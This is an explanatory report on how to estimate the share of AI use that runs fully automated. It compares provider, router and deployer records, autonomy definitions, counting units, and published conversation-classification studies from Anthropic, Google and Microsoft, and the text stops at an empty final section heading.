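# Measuring how much AI use is fully automated: methods and data sources

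## How AI systems are supplied, and who keeps records of their use

Fully automated use of AI is use in which no person reviews, approves or watches the system's actions before they take effect. For example, a program might use an AI model to check invoices overnight and then pay those the model classifies as valid. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft letter and reads it before posting it is supervising the AI, so that use is not fully automated. No company or public body can see all AI use, so anyone who wants to know what share of it is fully automated has to estimate that share from records that many firms keep for other purposes, such as billing, debugging and catching abuse.

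Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give the main reasons for wanting to know how much AI use is fully automated. A system that acts without a person can take several consequential steps in quick succession, and the harm may be large before anyone notices. Stopping the system can be hard once other processes depend on it. Some harms also can't be seen from within a single firm. For example, if an agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decision and then assesses the people it hired, the worst effects of a bias might appear only when someone compares many companies. They argue that societies need to know, at a minimum, how far they rely on these systems and whether that reliance is justified. The percentage of use that is fully automated helps measure reliance, but it doesn't show whether the reliance is justified, since an unsupervised meeting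 reminder and an unsupervised bank transfer both count towards it.

### From the developer to the user

The AI in question is mostly the large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, together with the software that companies build around it. A developer trains the model. A provider runs it and serves it to customers. A deployer puts it to work in its own product or process, and at the far end is a user, who often does not know which model is doing the work. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out. OpenAI develops its models, runs them and offers them to the public as ChatGPT. The French developer Mistral, by contrast, had Microsoft host its Mistral Large model, and the language-teaching company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's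 GPT-4. Each handover between firms matters for measurement, because customers expect their suppliers to treat their data as confidential. (The vocabulary is not settled. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that operates a system and serves it to users, which in many cases is the provider.)

A chat product usually has a person typing messages and reading the model's replies. Programs can send requests to the model through an API, an interface that doesn't require anyone to type. An API request may come from a program that a person is watching closely or from one that nobody is monitoring, and the two requests can look identical. Providers count and bill both chat and API use in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A request's token count, time and account are called metadata, to distinguish them from its content, which is the text itself.

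Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each such action is a tool call. A turn is the stretch of work between one human input and the moment the agent stops, and a session is a linked series of turns on one piece of work. A single turn can involve dozens of requests to the model, because the agent sends the result of each tool call back to the model to get the next step, often along with the earlier instructions and files. Agents therefore use far more tokens than people do. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies. Its average agentic request in October 2026 carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests it attributed to human use, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a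 Chinese news report on the company's annual study.

### The path of one insurance claim

The German insurer Allianz has described one of its agent systems in enough detail to follow a request through this chain. Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imagined case in which a customer in Adelaide loses 250 dollars' worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. Other agents check the policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and work out the payout. An audit agent then summarises their decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Less than five minutes pass between the filing and that final review.

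Allianz does not name the model behind Nemo, but insurers mostly buy such models from outside. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that they rely heavily on third-party suppliers. In January 2026, Allianz announced that it was developing agents with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for work that includes motor and health claims. So suppose a claims agent built like Nemo calls a Claude model through Bedrock, the service where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several developers.

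In that arrangement AWS is the provider. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so developers, including Anthropic, cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and the replies. A study by Anthropic of the content of its own logs would therefore miss this insurer. How much AWS keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock keeps nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, it keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and AWS may review them but does not pass them to Anthropic. These rules change quickly. In June 2026 AWS still described a setting that allowed it to share customers' data with developers, and customers had to accept that setting to use certain models. AWS now labels the setting legacy and shares no customer data with developers.

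If the insurer called Anthropic's API directly, Anthropic would be both developer and provider and could in principle examine prompts, replies and tool calls, though contracts and deletion schedules limit this. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud companies offered certain customers terms under which the provider logs no inputs or outputs but still checks for abuse in real time. Google's API logs expire after 55 days by default, according to its *Data Logging and Sharing*, so an analyst with a new question in December may find that the content from September is gone.

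A router would have broader but less detailed records. OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, including token counts and response times, but by default it does not store the text. The exceptions are customers who opt in (those who let the company use their text get a 1% discount), content that may show child sexual abuse, and certain models for which the router or the provider may keep text to prevent abuse. OpenRouter also anonymously categorizes a small sample of prompts. Its records show how much agents use the platform. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agentic API keys, meaning customer credentials whose traffic behaves like an agent's, sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Those keys accounted for only 21% of requests, and 凤凰网科技 reports the study's warning that a person may be closely supervising the activity on a key classed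 as agentic. The 79% figure is for agents on one router and does not show how much of the work ran unattended.

When the weather agent looks up the storm, an outside weather service may receive a query about Adelaide, but it learns nothing about the claim, the policy or the payout. It may not know that an AI system sent the query, since agents can bypass the interfaces meant for software and imitate a human visitor, as Chan and colleagues observe. Companies that protect many websites see more, but their figures differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare puts bots at 57.5% of webpage requests and says they overtook people in June 2026, while the French group Thales reports 53% for 2026 and dates the crossover to 2023. There is no standard way to measure bot traffic, and a bot is not necessarily an AI agent.

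The customer in Adelaide sees a web form and, later, a decision. Only the insurer holds all three records: the claim, the output of every agent, and the employee's decision on the payment.

### The review that the provider does not see

The employee's decision determines whether the claim counts as fully automated, but it may never pass through the model. The employee reads a summary and approves a payment in the insurer's own system. The provider sees only a burst of requests from software, with no human message among them, ending in a summary. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its study of its own API traffic, where an agent that looks autonomous may have "human review downstream that we cannot observe". The company also cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so the work of seven agents on one claim could appear as unrelated calls. It cannot always tell whether an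 action is real, either. For example, when Claude orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot determine whether anyone executes it.

If a company's staff review a model's output and the provider can't see it, the provider's estimate of full automation will be too high. The estimate can also be too low, because a prompt may still tell the model to prepare a recommendation for a claims handler long after handlers have stopped reading the recommendations. Allianz's food-spoilage claims system, Nemo, shows how this could happen. In November 2025, Allianz wrote that payout decisions are never automated, by design. In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* described the system again and said that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but it didn't say who decides on approvals. The process may not have changed, but if Allianz had let approvals go through without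 human review, most claims would have become fully automated, while the requests to the model could have stayed exactly the same.

Only the deployer, not the provider, cloud company or router, can measure how much of its AI use is fully automated, and some deployers can do so precisely. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and cases the system is uncertain about go to a person. That figure covers only claims for one product in one country, so it can't be used to infer the share in Allianz's motor insurance, let alone at a hospital or a bank.

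Deployers often have the records to produce more such figures. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), a law firm's summary of the EIOPA survey, reports that prompt and output logs are a key part of insurers' audit trails. Insurers in that survey were wary of full automation. Human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each action or decision before it takes effect, remained a core principle. DLA Piper, another law firm, counts only 84 agentic uses among the 957 that insurers reported, most of them at an early stage. The software that agents run on can record supervision more directly than prompt and output logs do. Anthropic lets organisations that use Claude Code, its coding agent, export a record of each tool call, with its tokens and cost and identifiers for the session and the prompt that set it off. The record also shows whether permission for the call came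 from a configuration setting, a script known as a hook, or a user. Anthropic's agent for office work logs the same distinction.

These records are close to the data that an estimate needs, but the organisation has to switch the export on, and the text of prompts is redacted unless it chooses otherwise. The records show whether a setting or a user's click gave permission for an action, but not whether someone was watching the screen in the first case or whether the user read anything before clicking in the second. Each organisation also sees only its own agents. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* pooled such records, combining Claude Code telemetry with data from the code-hosting site GitHub, but the result covers only programmers who use one product.

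### Use that leaves no central record

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so an analyst may have no model provider to ask about its use. If an insurer ran such a model on rented servers, the cloud company would hold billing records and basic data on how the hardware was running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that such data would probably let cloud companies develop ways to distinguish training a model from everyday use and to estimate the amount of computing involved. Finer details would require access to the customer's code and data, and the paper discusses nothing as detailed as whether a claims handler approved a decision. If the insurer used its own hardware, there would be no cloud company records at all. Stein and colleagues expect the hosts in that case to be small and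 scattered, which would make it difficult to collect usage data at scale.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues thought that companies serving models to users probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them and because using them was convenient. The second reason still holds, but the first is weaker when customers are willing to use a less capable model to save money, and many now are. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall in its average token price during 2026 to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Those customers' requests still go through a router, which has metadata on them. Nobody counts the people and companies that run the same models on their own hardware, or knows whether their use is more automated than the rest. One obvious reason to buy the hardware, though, is to process documents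 in bulk, which people tend to leave running overnight.

When an AI company uses its own models, one firm is developer, provider, deployer and user. Its records of that use are probably the best that exist, but outsiders see only what it publishes. Anthropic, for example, has reported that between August and December 2025 the average number of human interventions per session in its staff's use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These averages don't show how many sessions had no human intervention, which could be many or hardly any.

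## Deciding what counts as fully automated, and what to count

Anyone who reports a share of fully automated use has to decide which uses qualify and which units to count. These choices can matter more than errors in the data. For example, the share at a hypothetical firm described below is 1%, 33% or 71%, depending only on the unit.

### Four levels of action autonomy

One criterion in the OECD's 2022 *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* is action autonomy, which has four levels based on what a person has to do before the system's output takes effect. The OECD took these levels from a typology first used in aviation. The right-hand column applies each level to an insurance claim for spoiled food.

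| Level | What the system may do | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | It cannot act on its output, which a person may use or ignore | The system estimates the payout, and an employee decides and pays |
| Human in the loop | It acts if a person agrees | The system prepares the payment and sends it once an employee approves |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person vetoes | The system pays after ten minutes unless an employee who is watching stops it |
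| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement | The system pays |

Only the last level is fully automated use.

People often disagree about which level applies. In a 2021 OECD exercise, 151 volunteers each used a draft of the framework to classify one of seven real systems. On average, 56% chose the same one of three possible answers for the level of autonomy. For a credit-scoring system, no more than half of the 26 respondents agreed. The OECD's own documents also differ on a credit-scoring example. The full report rates its autonomy as low (in the loop), while OECD slides from the same year rate it as medium (on the loop). Both ratings could be right, since one bank may require an employee to approve every decision and another may only let employees overrule the system. The level therefore has to describe a particular deployment rather than a product or model.

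*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) shows how written rules can settle some of these disagreements. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. Its codebook, written for AI models to apply, uses the OECD's levels. The coder finds the act through which the harm occurred and asks who stood between that act and the people harmed. A person who approved or carried out the decision case by case before it took effect was in the loop. A person who monitored the system and could intervene was on the loop. If nobody reviewed the act or could stop it, the incident is out of the loop.

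The codebook adds rules for doubtful cases. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An organisation is in the loop only if one of its people reviews each case, so an account suspension triggered automatically by a threshold counts as out of the loop. When the records don't show who was involved, the coder enters "unknown". These rules probably make coding more consistent, but the paper doesn't show by how much, because it reports the two AI coders' agreement on five other labels and not on autonomy.

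The rule about the person harmed matters for chatbots. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) recount in *The Stochastic Gap* that Air Canada was liable for wrong guidance its customer-service chatbot gave on bereavement fares. A customer who reads such a reply is not supervising the chatbot for the airline, whereas someone who checks a chatbot's draft letter is supervising it. A workable rule for usage data is to count readers as supervisors only when the AI is working for them, not when an organisation is using it to deal with them.

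### Delegation, latitude and supervision

"Autonomy" can mean that a person has delegated a task, that the system has latitude to decide how to do it, or that nobody is supervising. These often come apart. Suppose a program sends payment reminders at 3 a.m., and a model fills in a fixed template. The firm has delegated the task and nobody is watching, but the model decides almost nothing. Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix a bug, and watches it work. The programmer has also delegated the task, and the agent chooses which files to read, what to change and how to test it. It has far more latitude than the reminder program, yet only the reminders are fully automated. (Anthropic's class of "automation" in its studies of conversations records delegation, so it would not separate the two.)

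*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scored six AI systems from 0 to 5, once for periods when a user was engaged with them and once for idle periods. On perceiving and acting in its environment, the coding agent Claude Code scored 4 during a user's task and 0 when idle. The three task agents in the study were active during idle periods only on a schedule, such as in nightly runs. The distinction between the two periods is useful even if the scores are wrong. The scores are weak evidence because one person assigned them all, mostly from public documentation, and had developed the top-scoring system.

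Many published scales combine these properties. In the scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the top level, full autonomy, requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control. The paper notes that no such agents are in operation yet. By that standard the fully automated share is zero, although Allianz already processes about half of its German pet insurance claims without a person. The scale in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also ends in full autonomy, but its user can still monitor the agent, which could count as human on the loop. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents by what an organisation authorises them to do rather than what they can technically do. That is closer to what needs measuring here, but staff may still watch an agent that has permission to run alone.

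Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally to mean independence from both human direction and human oversight, and had Claude score the autonomy of agents' actions from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 on average, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8. Reminders surely take less judgement than bug fixes, so they probably scored higher because no person appeared to be involved. An analyst can't calculate the share of unsupervised use by counting actions above a cut-off score, because a high score may reflect independence from either direction or oversight.

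### Hard cases

A claims handler who approves 400 payments in an hour spends nine seconds on each. The handler is formally in the loop but probably isn't reading much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI in software security, sets conditions that a human operator must meet to count as oversight. Usage records rarely show whether a person was paying attention, but they may show how long each approval took and how often the person refused. An analyst can use these data to publish two estimates of the fully automated share, one that treats every approval as supervision and another that counts approvals too quick for reading as fully automated. If the estimates are far apart, readers should know that the result depends on whether people actually reviewed what they quickly approved.

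Review of a sample is simpler to classify. If an employee checks one in 20 replies before they go out, 5% of replies are human-reviewed and the other 95% are fully automated. A company may describe the whole process as human-reviewed, and an analyst who accepts that description will put the automated share at zero.

Review counts as supervision only if it happens before the action takes effect, which may be long after the model has finished. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise puts systems that only inform people afterwards at its highest level, out of the loop. Payments that a model prepares overnight are supervised if an employee releases them at nine, but not if the model sends them overnight and the employee audits them at nine.

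It makes no difference whether the employee could get the money back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, separate from who approves it. The scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* combines the two at its third level, "under human supervision", which allows actions without explicit approval if they are reversible or other measures limit the damage. A fully automated share based on that scale would be too low for the definition used here.

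When one person watches many agents, the boundary between on the loop and out of the loop becomes unclear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight moving, as systems gain autonomy, from a human who decides, to a human who controls a class of actions, to a human who oversees a fleet and has a kill switch. An employee who oversees 200 agents, each taking one action a minute, has 0.3 seconds per action. Under the OECD's wording, all 200 agents might be on the loop because the employee could in principle veto anything, even though a kill switch can't reverse a bad payment that has already gone through. A stricter and more informative rule would count an action as supervised only if the employee could have noticed it in time to stop it.

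People may still be watching an AI when they aren't approving its actions. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, which suggests that at least some of them were watching.

An agent supervised only by another AI is fully automated, however good the supervising AI is. Allianz's food-spoilage claims count as supervised because of the employee's decision, not because of the audit agent. If a supervising model sends uncertain cases to a person, those cases are supervised and the rest are fully automated.

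### The share and its unit

Once each use has a label, the calculation is simple:

share = automated units ÷ all units

The denominator has to cover a specified population and period, such as all requests to one provider's API in October. It also has to include the uses that nobody could classify. If 20 of 100 uses are classified as automated, 50 as supervised and 30 as unknown, the automated share is between 20% and 50%. Dropping the unknown uses gives 29%, but that assumes they are automated at the same rate as the rest, and uses with poor records of human involvement may well be automated more often.

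The unit counted determines how much weight each use gets. In the table below, a workflow is a kind of process, such as handling food-spoilage claims, and a task is one piece of work with a result, such as settling one claim.

| Unit | Who can usually count it | How it skews the share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or session | Provider, for its own products | A two-line chat counts as much as a ten-hour job |
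| Request | Provider, router | Agents weigh more, since one turn can involve dozens of requests |
| Tool call | Provider, deployer | Long jobs weigh more, and use without tools disappears |
| Token | Provider, router | Jobs that reread long files weigh more |
| Task | Deployer | The result depends on how finely the deployer divides the work |
| Workflow | Deployer | A process that runs once a month counts as much as one that runs hourly |
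| Deployment | Deployer, or a regulator with a register | A pilot counts as much as a system with millions of users |

A hypothetical firm uses AI in three ways in a month. Its staff hold 900 chats of 3,000 tokens each, its programmers supervise 90 coding sessions of 200,000 tokens each, and it runs 10 unattended overnight jobs that process documents, using 5 million tokens each. Ten of the 1,000 sessions are fully automated, or 1%. One of the three workflows is fully automated, or 33%. The chats use 2.7 million tokens, the coding sessions 18 million and the overnight jobs 50 million, so the automated share of tokens is about 71%.

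All of these figures are correct, but they change for different reasons. If an engineer halves the tokens used by the overnight jobs, the token share falls from 71% to 55%, even though the firm supervises as much as before. If the coding sessions turn out to have been unwatched, the session share rises from 1% to 10% and the token share from 71% to 96%.

On OpenRouter, the agentic share of tokens is nearly four times the agentic share of requests, so the result depends on which is counted. It also depends on how the data are sampled. Anthropic sampled 998,481 API actions by tool call, and notes that this over-represents work with many steps, such as repeated edits to files. Its percentages describe the volume of agent activity, not the proportion of customers or deployments that run without supervision.

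### Steps and whole processes

A process can still need a person even when most of its steps run unattended. If a process has 20 steps, and each independently runs unattended with probability 0.95, the whole process runs unattended with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. So 95% of steps are fully automated, but only about 36% of whole processes are. For 90% of processes to run without a person, each step would have to run unattended about 99.5% of the time.

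The independence assumption rarely holds for real steps. If the same difficult 5% of cases need a person at every step, the other 95% run unattended from end to end. If instead every case needs a person at exactly one of its 20 steps, 95% of steps are still unattended, but no case runs unattended from end to end. So when 95% of steps are unattended, the end-to-end share can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Allianz's food-spoilage system, as the company described it in 2025, is at the low end of that range, because every claim involves a person even though most of the steps are unattended.

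Pal and Bhattacharya calculated both figures from a public log of purchasing at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as creating an order, recording the receipt of goods or clearing an invoice. The median case had five events. For each situation in the log, they asked whether past practice gave an agent enough guidance to choose the next step alone. In their model, a person stepped in if the log contained fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if the typical sum of money was large, or if the next step was too hard to predict. They measured unpredictability as entropy in bits. Two equally likely next steps give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

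With a limit of 1.5 bits, the model left 53.3% of steps to the agent, but only 7.1% of cases were completed without a person. At 2 bits, the figures were 72.2% and 49.6%. The share of cases completed without a person rose so steeply because a few common situations had been blocking most of them. In the last fifth of the cases, 33 situations fell between the two limits. They made up 13.4% of the steps, but 69.1% of cases included at least one of them.

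The 49.6% is also well above what we would expect if the decisions in a case were independent. A case of median length has four decisions after its first event, and 0.722 to the fourth power is about 27%. The comparison is rough because cases vary in length, but it fits what Pal and Bhattacharya found when they tested whether a simulated agent chose the right steps. In their test, a formula that assumed independence gave results that were too low, because a case that stayed on the usual route tended to remain easy.

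These percentages are modeled estimates of how much autonomy the historical record might justify. No AI agent handled the purchases, and a company could give an agent much more or much less autonomy than these estimates. An agent that runs unattended can also make mistakes. At the 2-bit limit, 42.3% of the later cases never triggered a call for a person, but the simulated agent matched every recorded next step in only 16.1%.

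### Matching the unit to the question

For questions about labour, the best unit is the task, weighted by the hours it would take a person. Tokens are a poor guide to labour because a model can use millions of them rereading files for a job that a clerk would finish in an hour. An analyst needs both the share of steps that are automated and the share of processes that are automated from start to finish. If software does 19 of the 20 steps in a process, the firm still needs employees for the remaining step, but it may need far fewer of them.

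Answering safety questions requires counting actions that change something outside the system, such as payments, deletions and messages, and listing irreversible ones separately. The absolute number matters as well as the share. If the invented firm's staff had 1,000 more chats, the automated share of sessions would halve to 0.5%, but the same ten jobs would still run overnight with nobody watching. An authority deciding which systems to inspect needs a list of deployments, with the level of oversight and the number of people affected for each.

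Tokens are a useful measure of market size because providers bill by them, but spending is a better one because prices differ between models. If the firm ran its overnight jobs on a model that cost a fifth as much per token as the one its staff used, those jobs would account for 71% of its tokens but only about a third of its bill.

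## Classifying conversations in a provider's logs

A provider that keeps the text of its customers' conversations can try to estimate how much each person left to the model. There are millions of conversations, too many for people to read, so providers use a language model to label them, then publish the totals. The best-known figures for "automated" AI use come from this method and range from under 10% to 77%. Differences in whether anyone was supervising explain very little of that range.

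### From a log to a published total

Anthropic classifies conversations with Clio, a tool that uses Claude to extract facts from them and reports those facts only in aggregate. The company first used Clio to measure automation in early 2025, when *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, analysed conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The procedure has five steps.

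Handa and colleagues sampled one million Claude conversations from free and Pro accounts between 16 and 23 December 2024. Random error in a sample that large is about a tenth of a percentage point. The gaps in coverage matter far more. The sample covers one week and one product, and it excludes business and API customers, who are the most likely to run Claude unattended.

**Label each conversation.** Claude answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. One facet is whether the conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, Claude matches it to a task in O\*NET, a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. That list is too long for a single prompt, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree with 12 branches at the top and 474 in the middle. Claude chooses a branch at each level. The automation figures come from another facet,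 how the person worked with Claude.

Analysts can count the labels by task, occupation or country. Clio can also group similar requests without a preset list of categories, which reveals uses that analysts didn't think to look for. In API traffic from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found clusters for writing personalised cold sales emails (0.47% of records) and for sorting emails under preset labels (0.23%). Tasks like these could easily run unattended, but the cluster names don't show whether they do.

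Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. This protects individuals' privacy and hardly affects the overall totals, though it can hide rare uses.

The series' data files, titled *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, list counts and percentages by country. For example, 1,533 (32.6%) of the sampled conversations from the United Arab Emirates in February 2026 were of the type Anthropic calls directive.

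### What Anthropic counts as automation

Claude assigns each conversation to one of five patterns, and Anthropic groups these into automation and augmentation.

| Pattern | What the person does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with minimal interaction | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly reports what happened, such as a new error message | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the model's output over several rounds | Augmentation |
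| Learning | Asks for an explanation rather than a finished task | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks the model to check the person's own work | Augmentation |

If a conversation fits several patterns, Claude picks the most frequent one. It can also answer "None", and the prompt tells it to do so liberally.

In a directive conversation, the person who delegated the task can still check the result before using it. Feedback loops depend even more on a person, who has to run the code and paste in the error. So on a chat product, nearly all of what Anthropic calls automation has a person between the model's reply and any effect it has. Handa and colleagues add that users may edit replies outside the chat window, which Clio can't detect, so the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured.

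People can also use a reply without reading it, and this is probably becoming more common as models produce more. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users, but their case shows why a request typed by a person is weak evidence that anyone checked the result.

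### The Anthropic series

The table gives the main results since the first paper. The dates are for the samples, and the reports came out one to two months later.

| Sample | Claude.ai, automation | Claude.ai, augmentation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024 | 43% | 57% | Not studied |
| 4–11 August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Lower ("decreased sharply") |

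The August figures come from Anthropic's (2025) September report and the changes the company gave in its next report. The 44% for February 2026 comes from *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary. Anthropic later restated the first result as 41% automation and 56% augmentation, probably because it now includes in the total conversations that fit no pattern.

On Claude.ai, automation first overtook augmentation in August 2025. The directive share had risen from 27% to 39% since the first sample, which suggested that people were growing more willing to hand over whole tasks. By November the directive share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But it had also changed the labelling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The company had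 previously found that such changes have modest effects, but even a modest effect could account for some or all of the four-point fall in the automation share. Relabelling the August conversations with the newer model would show how much of the fall was real.

The Claude.ai series has stayed between 43% and 49% while agents have come to dominate traffic elsewhere, such as on OpenRouter. One reason is that work suited to agents has been leaving the chat product. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. An analyst who followed only the chat series would miss most of this change.

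### Why the API figures are hard to interpret

The API figure of 77% looks more relevant to full automation, since much API traffic comes from software. However, Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it labels single pairs of prompt and response, some of which come from the middle of a longer session. A directive conversation is one with little back-and-forth, and a single pair can show little of it. So some of the gap between the API and Claude.ai may come from labeling single pairs rather than from how people use the two products.

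For February 2026, Anthropic reported that coding was moving into "more automated workflows" on the API, yet the measured automation share there fell sharply. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each as a distinct task. In the original labelling prompt, Anthropic told Claude to focus on how "the human" structures requests. In an agent's traffic, the "human" message may be the result of a tool call or an instruction from another program. If Anthropic used similar wording for the API, a program that asks for one revision after another could look like a person refining a draft, and Claude would label it augmentation.

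If so, the API share isn't an upper limit on full automation, because it may leave out agents whose input is mostly their own earlier output. It also counts requests whose output a person reviews later.

### Autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5

In January 2026 Anthropic added a separate measure, AI autonomy, which rates how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. Claude scores each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). A request to translate a paragraph into French, for example, counts as automation but scores low on autonomy. The company used a different scale, from 1 to 10, for individual agent actions.

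Anthropic's June 2026 report, the latest in the series as of mid-November, replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, which makes daily and weekly patterns visible. It also used the scale to compare products. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), which the report groups together. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest came from differences in what they were producing, since apps and websites leave more decisions open than translations do.

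Model choice explains only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model class, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

The practical meaning of 0.37 points is unclear. The average would rise by that much if 37% of sessions scored one point higher, or if about 9% went from 1 to 5. Only the second change would suggest that a new group of users had handed over nearly all the decisions. An average score therefore can't be converted into a share of automated use, and the distribution of scores would be more useful.

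The report's comparison of blog posts is easier to interpret, because counting prompts takes less judgement than scoring autonomy. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. People therefore gave far less direction in Claude Code, though they may still have watched the session, and many presumably read the post before publishing it.

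The June report gives no overall automation share to extend the series. Its example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the first paper's prompt, a person who refines the model's output is doing task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The example may just be careless, but if the labelling has changed in the same way, later automation shares would be higher than earlier ones for the same behaviour.

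### Google's ATLAS study

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed about 14.7 million interactions from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and unpaid use of the Gemini API between 6 and 19 April 2026. Fewer than 10% of workplace interactions involving non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, fully automated a task. For routine cognitive work, more than a quarter of conversations were aimed at automation. The study is the source of the broader claim that fewer than 10% of all workplace interactions fully automate a task, which its findings do not support.

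Iscenko and colleagues don't give a single figure for all work, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Non-routine cognitive tasks made up about 65% of work interactions, routine cognitive tasks about 21%, and interpersonal and manual tasks about 14%. Suppose that the automation shares were 10%, 25% and 5% respectively. The total would then be

0.65 × 10% + 0.21 × 25% + 0.14 × 5% ≈ 12%.

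The true figure could be a few points higher or lower, because the study gives only limits for the first two shares and reports that the others are lower still.

The definition of task automation is stricter than Anthropic's definition of automation. It requires that a user ask the AI to carry out the core of a work task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. A request for a draft that the user would have to edit substantially counts as "partial drafting and generation". The other categories are review, ideation and looking up information. Like Anthropic's patterns, the categories describe what the user seems to want, so a request for a finished product counts as automation even if the user then checks the result carefully.

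Google also labels at a different stage. Its pipeline removes identifying details, summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries into clusters, dropping any cluster with fewer than 10 users. A Gemini model then assigns one intent to each cluster. If 300 conversations in a cluster ask for finished work and 700 ask for drafts, the model will probably label the cluster as drafting, and the 300 will not be counted as automation. Automation can also be overcounted in clusters where it is the majority, but those are probably uncommon if automation is rare overall. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can contain several intents and call the method preliminary.

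Anthropic's first paper gives some idea of how much detail clustering loses. When Handa and colleagues assigned clusters, rather than individual conversations, to occupations, the results for broad occupational groups correlated with the originals at 0.95 or better. For individual tasks, the correlation was as low as 0.47. They didn't repeat the test for automation, so it's unclear which result is the better guide to Google's intent labels.

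The sample probably lowers the figure too. ATLAS has no content from Google Workspace, the coding product Antigravity, or the paid Gemini API, including business use through Google Cloud. An analyst would look for unattended use there first. The study is good evidence about how people use Google's chat and search products at work, but it can't show that businesses rarely automate whole tasks with Gemini.

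### Microsoft's separation of goals and actions

In *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers studied 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's chatbot at the time. They gave each conversation two sets of labels, one for what the user was trying to do and one for what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to teach someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no labels in common.

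Labeling the user's goal separately from the AI's action distinguishes cases that a single task label would merge. If the goal and the action are both to write a report, the AI is doing the work the user wants done. If the user is fixing a printer and the AI is explaining how, the person still does the job. But the Copilot study doesn't provide an automation share comparable to Anthropic's or Google's, since an AI that writes a report may be producing a first draft or the final version. In either case, a person was normally there to read the answer, because Copilot was a chat product.

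### How much of the disagreement is real

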